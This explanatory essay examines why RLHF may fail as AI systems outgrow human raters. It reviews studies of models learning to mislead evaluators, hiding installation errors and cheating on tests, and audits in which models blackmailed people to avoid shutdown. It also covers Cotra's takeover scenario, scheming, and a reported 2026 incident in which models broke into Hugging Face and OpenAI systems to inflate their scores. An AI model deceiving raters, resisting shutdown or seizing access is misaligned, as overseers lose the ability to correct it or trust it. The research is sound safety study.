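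Everyday examples may also make judging look easier than it would be during training. Reinforcement learning pushes a system towards whatever raters approve of, so the faults that remain are disproportionately the ones raters miss. Leike raised this objection to his own plan to use AI systems for alignment research, since the systems would have an incentive to make proposals that "look good to humans" but contain a fundamental flaw.

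### Learning from tasks that people can judge

A system trained with RLHF only on tasks that people can judge might still behave well on harder ones, much as a person who learns honesty in small matters may be honest in large ones. If so, raters would not need to judge the harder tasks.

Leike told 80,000 Hours that RLHF trains a system to avoid the kinds of mistakes that people would find. The system might learn to avoid all mistakes, including ones that only it would recognize, or it might learn to avoid only the mistakes people would find. Both rules earn the same reward on every task that raters judge correctly, so the raters' comparisons cannot show which one the system has learned. The rules lead to different behaviour only where raters would miss a mistake.

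OpenAI expected strong models to have "excellent latent capabilities" from their training on text before RLHF, which people might be able to draw out with flawed supervision. It wrote that if people cannot supervise complex tasks, developers will have to make sure that models generalize as intended from easier tasks that people can supervise. OpenAI began experiments on this in 2023, using a small model to supervise a larger one.

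This is the best reply to the claim that training beyond the limit rewards appearances, but it works only if developers keep misleading comparisons out of the training data. Suppose raters judge 950 comparisons correctly and are fooled in 50. The 950 correct judgements fit both of Leike's rules, but the 50 errors fit only the rule about mistakes that people would find, so even a small number of errors favours the wrong rule. To remove them, developers would need to know which tasks are beyond the raters, and Leike said he didn't know how they would do this. He worried that a system would come to know better than its supervisors which tasks they could judge, and would do whatever it liked on the others. Such a system could make a treacherous turn, behaving well while people can judge it and differently once misbehaviour would succeed.

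### An experiment with misled raters

In September 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary RLHF makes language models more convincing to people but no more accurate. Most earlier studies had deliberately created misleading models, for example by training them on intentionally bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether the problem would arise when nobody intended it.

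The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Both tasks had known right answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each.

For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models. One learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments on the same kind of question, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare answers from different models. The team had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for coding, so it used a simple rule that imitated the evaluators. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the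 model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. This rule agreed with human evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

Thirty-five evaluators with reading experience then judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for judging correctly. The table gives the results before and after training.

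| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs, but the models had barely become more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy even fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward, and interprets this as a sudden shift to a persuasive style that the flawed reward favoured. In the first row of the table, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right, like the fooled raters in the numerical example.

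Wen and colleagues looked for other explanations for why evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained. The evaluators tried just as hard on the trained models' outputs. They used all three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The effect was not caused by a few gullible people either, since between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes, depending on the setting. When the team rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than they had after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the flawed reward had taught the models to mislead.

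The trained models became better at arguing for wrong answers. They invented statistics and quotations that looked relevant, while the untrained models sometimes invented nonsense. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. A wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

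Even if its results are taken at face value, the experiment tested people who had only three minutes. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge these tasks if they had longer. The experiment is therefore closer to the problem of cost than to the evaluation limit.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also found serious problems with the setup when they later examined the code and reran one of the three settings for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published through the ICLR machine learning conference. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), but the code cut them off after a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the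 passages at all. As a result, neither the trained model nor the reward models had much chance of learning which answers were correct, and in reruns the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

For the Chatbot Arena setting, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent. When they kept the newer model but hid the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

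Their rerun did not include human evaluators, so it did not measure whether the improved model still misled people. It also left out the other reading setting and the programming one. About a third of the coding problems had been cut short, but they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming result. They accepted that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and disputed only how strongly the experiment showed this for normal RLHF.

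The original team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. They said they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. But their paper mentioned neither choice, and a reader would have taken the setup for ordinary RLHF. The reading results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

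The two sets of experiments support the argument more than they agree with each other. Training did not improve accuracy when the judge had no access to the facts, but did when the judge had access. This is consistent with the claim that RLHF stops improving a system when its reward no longer tracks quality. The evidence that training then makes people easier to fool comes from the original human study, whose programming result has held up best. Later papers still cite the study, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* calls it the closest earlier result to its own work, but these citations are not replications.

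### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also make mistakes when they can't see part of a system's work. OpenAI's grasping robot fooled raters in 2017 because they saw it from only one angle. An AI assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work where its user can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does in such cases.

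They described a rater who sees only some observations, such as a log file, and compares two logs by how good the hidden events probably were, using a formula like Bradley and Terry's. A reward model that doesn't account for the hidden events will learn how good each course of action looks to the rater. Reinforcement learning then finds the system that looks best to the rater.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or run a command that hides it. When the log shows nothing, the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rater values a visible failure at −3, a hidden one at −5, and no attempt at 0. A rater who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an empty log conceals a failure values the empty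 log at −0.5. That is better than the −3 for a visible failure, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. A rater who thinks the chance is 90 per cent values the empty log at −4.5 and prefers to see the error. With these numbers, training teaches the assistant to hide errors whenever the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 60 per cent.

A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed messages, which the rater would rather not read. If the rater doubts that an empty log means success, RLHF trains the assistant to produce the detailed messages anyway. Lang and colleagues compared this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

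"When Your AIs Deceive You" describes two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, people overestimate a system more than they would the best possible one, and it looks better to them as a result. In overjustification, people underestimate a system less than they would the best one, but it performs worse. The paper's main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that the best system does not also look best to the rater. Under these assumptions, a system that looks best to the rater without being the best must show at least one of the two failures.

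The proof starts from the fact that, for any system, how good it looks minus how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Suppose the best system is worth 10 but looks worth 8, while another is worth 6 but looks worth 9. The difference is −2 for the best system and +3 for the other. It can be higher for the other system only if people overestimate that system more or underestimate it less, which are the two failures. The same reasoning works for any numbers, because the system RLHF selects always looks better than the best one and is always worse.

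The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them would not remove the problem. It also applies to Direct Preference Optimization. It does not establish how often RLHF will select the wrong system, or how much worse that system will be. The mismatch would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, though Lang and colleagues called this unrealistic.

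They then asked whether developers could correct for the hidden part if they knew exactly what the rater could see and believed. Developers could do so in the example with the long messages, where the rater's choices contain enough information to recover what the rater wants, but not in the example with hidden errors. There, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant hid errors, so the comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. Many different sets of preferences would produce the same choices, and some of them would reward the assistant for hiding errors.

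In four small simulations of these examples, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour. A version that accounted for what the rater could not see learned it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. This version also needed an exact description of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. The researchers suggested that raters might instead question the system about what they could not see. This would help only if the system reported what it knows, and in 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu had left unsolved the problem of getting a system to do that.

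## What the developers meant by failure, and how sure they were

People who say that RLHF will fail may mean that training will stop improving the system, that the system will produce outputs that look good but are not, or that it will behave well only while people are judging it (a treacherous turn). More accurate ratings would prevent the first two failures but not the third, because the ratings in that case are already correct. Christiano and Leike, who have written the most about RLHF's limits, were much surer that raters would start making mistakes than that a treacherous turn would happen.

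Suppose a company uses RLHF to train a system that writes payment software for banks, and the programs become too complicated for the raters to follow. If the raters can only guess which of two programs is better, the system stops improving but keeps the skill it already had. The company may not notice for a while, because it relies on the same raters to measure progress.

If raters tend to prefer tidy-looking programs, training favours a tidy program with a security hole over an untidy one without a hole, so approval rises but the software gets no safer.

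Suppose all the programs are good and the raters correctly approve them. The system might be writing good software only because approval gets it installed at the banks. Once it is running there, it starts moving money or copying itself to other computers.

| What goes wrong | Why it happens | Would accurate ratings prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops improving the system | Raters cannot tell better outputs from worse ones | Yes |
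| Outputs look good but are not | Raters share a mistake, and training exploits it | Yes |
| The system behaves well only while people judge it | Good behaviour earns the reward, whatever the system is aiming at | No |

### Why accurate ratings would not reveal a treacherous turn

In 2023, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Leike whether, with perfectly accurate feedback, avoiding mistakes would be the same as avoiding the mistakes that people notice. Leike agreed that it would, but said nobody has such feedback. He said he could never find all the bugs in a complicated program himself.

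In the same interview, he said his team also had to distinguish a system that truly wants to help people from one that only pretends to, although both "look exactly the same when we're looking". Accurate feedback doesn't solve this, because both systems deserve the same ratings.

Testing for longer may not help either. Suppose developers think a new system is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, and it does well on 3,000 tasks in a row. If a pretender would slip up on average once in every thousand tasks, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 3,000, so the odds are now about 20 to 1 that the system is sincere. But if a pretender can tell when people are testing it and never slips up then, both kinds of system would have a perfect record, and the odds would still be even after three million tasks.

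Developers would therefore need evidence other than ratings. Leike pointed out that researchers can look inside a neural network, erase its memory, and check whether it gives consistent answers in different situations. He also wanted to carefully train deceptive models to find out whether his team's tests would catch them.

A treacherous turn also requires more of the system than the other failures do. The system must have aims beyond the task, know enough about its situation to recognize when people are judging it, and be able to wait. Someone can therefore be confident that raters will fail on hard tasks and still doubt that a treacherous turn will happen.

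In January 2023, Christiano gave two reasons to expect trouble from simple versions of training on human evaluations. Evaluating the consequences of an action is hard, and a treacherous turn could do damage too quickly for people to detect or correct it. He added that the likelihood of such a turn is hard to estimate during training.

### Cotra's argument

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra argued in detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that training on human feedback would lead to a treacherous turn. Cotra was not one of RLHF's developers, though she had written "Eliciting latent knowledge" with Christiano. The method she discusses is a much larger version of RLHF, in which a company trains one powerful model on many kinds of difficult work, such as writing software and making forecasts, using human feedback and other measures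 of performance.

She argued that AI systems would more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions held:

- Companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before the models are capable of defeating humanity.
- Training larger models in this way on harder tasks eventually produces AI that can advance science and technology on its own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

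Cotra described an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Because Magma wants a model that can do original research, it trains Alex to understand the world and make long-term plans. Alex can then work out that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and what kinds of mistakes its evaluators make. Cotra called this knowledge situational awareness.

People misjudge some things in predictable ways, so deceiving them sometimes earns Alex more reward than honesty does. Training pushes Alex towards whatever earns the most reward, and Alex understands people well enough to see when deception would earn more. Cotra expected it to "play the training game", which means looking safe at all times and manipulating people when that would raise its reward. She thought several of the most obvious safety measures would not prevent this.

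Magma then releases many copies of Alex to do research. They change the world faster than people can follow, and people keep rewarding them according to whether things seem to be going well. At some point Alex could get more reward by taking control of its rewards and stopping anyone from regaining that control. Cotra argued that Alex would also have reason to seize power if it cared about something other than reward, because power would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that.

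Alex's only reason to deceive Magma's raters during training is that they make mistakes. But even if they never made one, a model that cared only about reward could still get more of it later by taking over. Perfect raters might help indirectly, since a model rewarded only for honest work may come to value honest work, but nobody knows how often that would happen.

Cotra thought that if people caught Alex attempting a takeover and punished it, Alex would probably become more patient. Suppose, using invented numbers, that obedience is worth 10 to Alex, a successful takeover 1,000 and a failed one −100. An attempt is then worthwhile once its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If Magma increases the penalty for failure to −1,000, Alex waits until the chance is just over 50 per cent, when people are less able to stop it.

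This calculation assumes that punishment changes only what the model loses by failing, but training also changes the model itself and might make it less inclined to try. Wiblin raised a version of this issue with Leike, asking whether a model would learn to dislike lying, or to lie whenever it could get away with it, if raters caught it nine times out of ten but rewarded the tenth lie. Wiblin said that people have very different intuitions about this. Leike replied that nobody knew, and that the best way to find out was to run experiments.

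Carlsmith, in his report on "scheming", separates models that pursue reward from schemers, which fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He considers schemers the most frightening. A reward-seeking model might still try to take control, but developers could influence it through the rewards they give. A schemer that is playing along would be harder to influence. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on badly designed graded tasks. The model cheated on other graded tasks but otherwise behaved about as well as the ordinary model.

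Cotra said that her conclusion depended on her assumptions. She assumed that companies would race ahead and neglect the danger so that she could work out what would happen without special precautions, but she did not necessarily believe either assumption. She thought the training method could plausibly scale as far as her scenario required. She also expected progress to be slower than in her simplified story and to involve several specialized models.

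She worried that basic safety measures would be enough to make AI products sell without reducing the danger of an AI takeover. These measures could fix the everyday problems that put customers off, such as prejudiced remarks or accidentally deleting someone's code.

### Christiano in January 2023

Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended his earlier work on RLHF, which he had seen as a first step towards better methods. He expected simple versions of training on human evaluations to run into difficulties and thought they might turn out to be "totally unworkable". He said he had held this view since 2015.

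But he did not know whether these difficulties would become fatal before or after AI was powerful enough to transform society completely. The order matters because AI that powerful would also transform alignment research and could help people replace RLHF. If RLHF breaks down sooner, people will have to find a replacement with much less help. He also noted that even if simple versions failed, many proposed fixes would still train AI systems on expensive human evaluations.

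Christiano disagreed with alignment researchers who thought the whole approach was hopeless. He wrote that almost all of their arguments apply only once AI has passed human level, and that it isn't clear how far past that level they start to apply. He also thought they underrated the possibility of fundamental improvements to RLHF.

They disagreed most about deceptive alignment, in which a model with other aims behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. Christiano considered it a "completely open empirical question" how likely this was if developers took simple countermeasures. The existing arguments showed it was plausible but could not justify a probability of 90 per cent rather than 50.

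He meant 50 per cent to describe how much the arguments could establish, not to be his own forecast. It also wasn't his estimate of RLHF's chance of working, since raters' mistakes could make it fail without any deceptive alignment. He thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously. He was fairly hopeful about AI that is only slightly better than people, and thought that solving the more tractable problems would give a good chance of aligning it.

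### Leike grows more hopeful

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, Leike published an essay called "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach". In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, just after OpenAI had announced a new team to pursue his team's plan, he repeated his doubts about RLHF but called the plan "pretty likely" to work. The two views are compatible because the plan was to replace RLHF before it failed.

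He was much less confident about systems vastly smarter than people. He didn't know how to align them, thought nobody did, and suggested that people alive today might not be able to solve the problem. He therefore proposed aligning only the next generation of models, well enough that they could help align the generation after. At each step, the researchers would need to be confident they could trust the model's help.

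Leike moved to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. Early in 2025 he became worried because companies were using much more reinforcement learning to make models better at long tasks, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot", as he put it. He wrote his colleagues a memo about this, but admitted in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that it had not aged well.

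By then Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His main evidence came from automated audits. In these audits, one AI system sets up a scenario for the model under test, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI system then judges its behavior. Leike called these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November.

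He concluded that simple measures can greatly change a model's behaviour. His team had found models that would act against their operators, often by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. The team made some additional training data to correct this, and the rate dropped to essentially zero, starting with Sonnet 4.5.

The audits are good evidence about misbehaviour that a model shows in a test, but weaker evidence about a treacherous turn, because a model that recognizes an audit might behave well for that reason. Leike's team looked into this and found a set of training data that made an early version of Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested. They removed the data, and the finished model noticed tests much less often and also misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well only because it noticed the tests, it should have misbehaved more. Leike concluded that awareness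 of tests had a fairly small effect on the results, though he could not say the same for other companies' models.

However, Anthropic also used the audits to decide what to fix. In 2023 Leike had told 80,000 Hours that developers should not train a system with the same methods they use to check it, because a model trained on the test will pass it. A model can improve on the audited scenarios faster than it improves elsewhere.

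Leike wrote that his team was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can understand what today's models produce. He expected that once people cannot, the work would feel like trying to raise a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it was unsolved. His team had made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers.

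Leike had not changed his mind about RLHF, but he had become more hopeful about building a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and that the team trusts more than itself. He thought this would be much easier than aligning a superhuman system, because his team could follow the model's work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* suggests that handing safety research to AI may be the only option, but not necessarily a good one.

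In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one of Leike's colleagues at Anthropic agreed with him that most current language models are pretty well aligned, and differed mostly in putting more weight on the unsolved part of alignment. The paper was adapted from an internal document, and Leike gave comments on it.

### Amodei, Irving, Schulman and Legg

Amodei has become somewhat more reassuring about where models get their motives. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as writing that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from their first training on human text. This matters for the treacherous turn because a model that already understands human values doesn't have to be taught them from scratch with rewards, and is less likely to end up with strange aims. But people also lie and seek power, so this is only partly reassuring. Amodei was not making a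 forecast about RLHF or retracting the 2018 prediction about human judgment that he co-wrote.

The same article describes other researchers who became more hopeful. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage. This is a good reason to expect raters' mistakes to be fixable as long as someone eventually notices them, but it is less reassuring about a treacherous turn, which people would notice only when it was hard to reverse. Neither he nor anyone else in the article claims that unaided raters could supervise superhuman systems.

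Irving, Schulman and Legg's expectations are less clear. "AI Safety via Debate", which Irving co-wrote in 2018, gave no date or probability for the failure it described, and none of the three is known for a later estimate of when human feedback will break down or how likely that is.

### Christiano in 2026

Christiano's forecast for RLHF itself had changed little by October 2026. He told reporters before a series of lectures in Toronto that RLHF was "extremely difficult to scale" and would "probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. As in 2023, he gave no date. He said several groups were working on alternatives but that it was unclear which would succeed. He put the chance of success for his own organization, the Alignment Research Center, closer to 10 per cent than 50.

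Christiano was far more worried about AI in general. In his Hinton Lectures, given from 9 to 11 November, he said there was a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. He guessed that the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if people developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, but hoped it was much lower because he did not expect them to do so. He had no quantitative model behind these numbers, and said someone else might say 10 per cent or 90. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that in the second lecture he said there was a material risk even within six to 18 months.

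Wiblin, who introduced the lectures when 80,000 Hours republished them, summarized Christiano's view that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano himself called the available fixes "promising but partial".

This is close to Cotra's argument, but Christiano could now point to a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing new models that found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks. *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), a report on the lectures in the Mexican newspaper El Diario de Sonora, gives his account of what followed. The models realized that they would lose marks if the evaluators caught them, and they broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts code and AI models,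 to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. Christiano asked what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way.

The incident is evidence that models can hide misbehaviour and go to great lengths for a high score. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the models were cheating on automated evaluations and no rater misjudged an answer that was too difficult to follow. If anything, it complicates the hope that automatic checks can avoid the limits of human judgment, because a sufficiently capable system may attack the checks. It also differs from a full treacherous turn, since according to Wiblin's summary the models had not come to see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

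In *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks, in Patel's words, that "no single current approach has better than even odds" of letting people control superintelligence. This forecast covers every current method, including those meant to replace RLHF, though better grading and fixing the ways models cheat would help for the next few generations.

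Several approaches to alignment could together have a good chance of success even if each had less than even odds. If three independent approaches each had a 40 per cent chance of working, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one worked. But the approaches are unlikely to be independent. If one fails because people cannot check what a superhuman system is doing, the others may fail for the same reason.

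In the interview, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was to expect slower progress. It remarks that, apart from the timing, he might have described much the same world in 2016.

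The faster progress makes his earlier uncertainty about RLHF more serious. In 2023 he answered the pessimists partly by saying that most of their arguments applied only to AI beyond human level. By late 2026 he thought AI systems much better than people at almost everything might exist within a year. He was still uncertain whether deceptive alignment would occur, but he expected to have much less time to find out.

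The commentary on the interview also gives reasons why an incident like the one in July might not end in a takeover. A system might get the score it was after and have no further use for control, or it might decide that attacking people was too risky. Developers might also notice in time. Partly for these reasons, someone can accept Christiano's account of training and still think a takeover unlikely.

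Leike and Christiano were partly looking at different evidence. Leike wrote six months before the July incident, mainly about the average behaviour of Anthropic's models in audits. Christiano was discussing a rare failure at OpenAI and how much worse such a failure would be with more capable systems. Both could be right. If a company makes serious misbehaviour ten times rarer but runs its systems a hundred times as often, it has ten times as many incidents, and more capable systems can do more damage in each one.

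Both men also had a stake in the subject. Leike was reporting on his own team's work at Anthropic. Christiano runs an organization that is developing a backup in case today's methods fail, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. They disagree about how reassuring the progress so far is, but both still expect human feedback to become unreliable when people can no longer follow what AI systems are doing.

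## RLHF as a first step and a baseline

Some of RLHF's developers expected it to break down. They often described it as a first step or a baseline, by which they meant at least four things: RLHF could supply a part that better methods need, set the standard that new methods have to beat, be the simplest thing a developer would do anyway, or make failures visible while people can still study them. Any of these could be true of a method that never works on superhuman systems.

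### A part that later methods need

In January 2023, Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He recalled that before then, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical "for more boring reasons" than the ones that worried him, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it did work. They presumably thought it would take too many judgments.

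Christiano already wanted to try methods such as iterated amplification, but he could not build them without a way to train AI systems using slow judges. Plain RLHF has the same problem, because its judge is a person. In debate, the judge is a person who has heard two AI systems argue, and in recursive reward modeling it is a person with AI assistants. In all of these methods, a reward model has to learn from a small sample of judgments and predict the rest. The 2017 paper showed that this was practical.

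In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) gave a similar reason for studying reward models, which they call preference models. They pointed out that some proposals for aligning more advanced AI have models train or evaluate each other, and that these proposals may only be as reliable as the preference models they use.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, compared RLHF to backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust a neural network during training. He expected both to be part of any good alignment plan but would not call either one a plan.

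Even if later methods need RLHF, it may not have been needed as early as 2017. Christiano said the most compelling argument against his work's impact was that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could have worked on something else until the models were large enough.

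### A standard for new methods to beat

In a 2022 discussion of her essay on AI takeover, someone asked Cotra why safety-minded people worked on RLHF at all. One reason she gave was that it provides a realistic baseline, so researchers can tell whether a new method works better than human feedback. For example, if raters with AI assistants catch 60 per cent of the errors in a set of programs, the assistants have helped only if equally careful raters catch fewer without them.

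Anthropic's papers show how the baseline can change. In 2021, Askell and colleagues asked whether simple prompting was a workable baseline. They gave a language model 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant behaved well, and let it continue in the same manner. A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a model trained to imitate the effect of such a prompt as the baseline for its RLHF models.

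By December 2022, RLHF had become a baseline for newer methods. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a way to make a helpful assistant harmless using an AI system's judgments, and compared the results with models trained with RLHF on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new method also relied on RLHF, because it started from a model already trained that way to be helpful.

Askell and colleagues thought prompting would have significant limitations, because it may only teach a model to imitate some mix of what is in its training data. It was still a useful baseline for other methods, because it took few resources and worked better than they had expected.

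### What a developer would do anyway

Shlegeris thought that discussions of whether RLHF was "a promising alignment strategy" mixed up several questions, and in December 2022 he answered them separately.

He first asked whether people should try to build a powerful AI system using RLHF with feedback from unaided humans. He called this the baseline, a scheme for developers who "didn't really try much at all". He thought it was pretty likely, though not certain, to go badly, and he believed few alignment researchers were seriously proposing it.

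He thought RLHF could be part of a good plan. People might give feedback with help from AI and software, while others searched for inputs that make the model behave very badly. But he was sure that improving RLHF alone would never produce a solid plan, because better training neither corrects raters' misjudgments of the outputs nor reveals a model that is waiting for a chance to seize power.

Improvements could still matter, because a small team of the best raters could supply thousands of judgments but not millions. But cheaper training might also bring powerful AI sooner, so he did not usually recommend working on such improvements or funding them. He was much keener on research that used RLHF as a building block. One commenter called this his most controversial opinion and complained that he had given little argument for it.

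Developers had commercial reasons to use RLHF too. Bai and colleagues found that it made small models worse on many tests of ability but generally improved their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models" without this kind of training. Amodei, one of RLHF's developers, was a co-author, so he was recommending it for products while also researching what might replace it.

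One reason on Cotra's list was that, without human feedback, developers might train AI entirely on automated rewards, such as those for winning games or proving theorems, and hope that it learned to follow instructions. Safety researchers therefore wanted to move AI companies towards human feedback.

This only partly worked, since companies adopted human feedback but still use automated rewards. The worry about automated rewards looks justified, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat automated evaluations.

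### Making failures visible

Christiano thought that people could make reasonable arguments about how RLHF would eventually fail, but would learn more by building and studying it. Doing so would also help convince others, since few people would accept that RLHF would not fix some speculative problem if nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem.

Askell and colleagues made a similar case for building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They shared the concern that aligning extremely capable AI would be qualitatively different from aligning the models they had. But they thought the best way to explore the problem was to "first establish an aligned baseline at current capability levels". If this worked, they would study how well their methods worked on larger models and try to make those methods fail. If they and others kept failing to establish a baseline, they would learn which problems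 were hardest, and the lack of progress would be a persuasive argument for spending more on alignment and being more cautious about building larger models.

Bai and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to exploit flaws in its reward model. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a language model to score well on one reward model and used the other to score its answers as well. The two sets of scores agreed quite closely for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model was exploiting that reward model's quirks.

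This test can't detect mistakes that the raters share. Both halves came from the same pool of comparisons, so both reward models would learn the same mistakes and agree.

Once people use a model, they find failures that its developers did not look for. Some customers told OpenAI that they found InstructGPT much less creative than the models it was based on, which public benchmarks had not shown. Researchers can also use current systems to make older worries more precise. On AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, who co-wrote "When Your AIs Deceive You", said his team wanted to work out mathematically how the deception people had speculated about might arise in the RLHF used on deployed models.

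This reason for building RLHF assumes that today's failures resemble later ones. In a 2022 forum discussion, a sceptic considered a chatbot that misleads customers about a product. The sceptic argued that training it to stop would probably make it more honest if it could not plan strategically, but might teach it to hide its intentions if it could. The sceptic was very unsure about this, and others replied that simpler forms of deception would probably show up earlier, as they do in animals.

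### OpenAI's plan of August 2022

Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu relied on several of these ideas in the alignment plan that OpenAI published on 24 August 2022. Its three parts were to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and train them to do alignment research.

OpenAI was already using RLHF as its main method of aligning its products, and InstructGPT had taken about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that aligning these products was much easier than aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at least comparable to people's. They reasoned that most of the tasks customers set were not hard for people to supervise, and that the models were not smarter than people. They did not expect RLHF "to be sufficient to align AGI", but thought it was worth perfecting because it was a core building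 block for the proposals they were most excited about.

This is the clearest evidence of what Schulman expected before ChatGPT. Three months before his team released it, he put his name to the expectation that RLHF would not be enough, which he had not stated in his earlier papers.

The second part addressed the limits of human evaluation. OpenAI had started training models to help raters find flaws, so that people could keep providing the feedback for training on harder tasks. Leike, Schulman and Wu warned that these assistants could amplify even subtle biases of their own.

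The third part had a more modest goal than finding a method that would work for AI of any ability, which the developers thought was probably very hard. They aimed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. They expected it to be easier to align than a general system because it would need to match people only in the relevant skills. People would then spend more of their time reviewing its research, which the developers thought was substantially easier than producing it.

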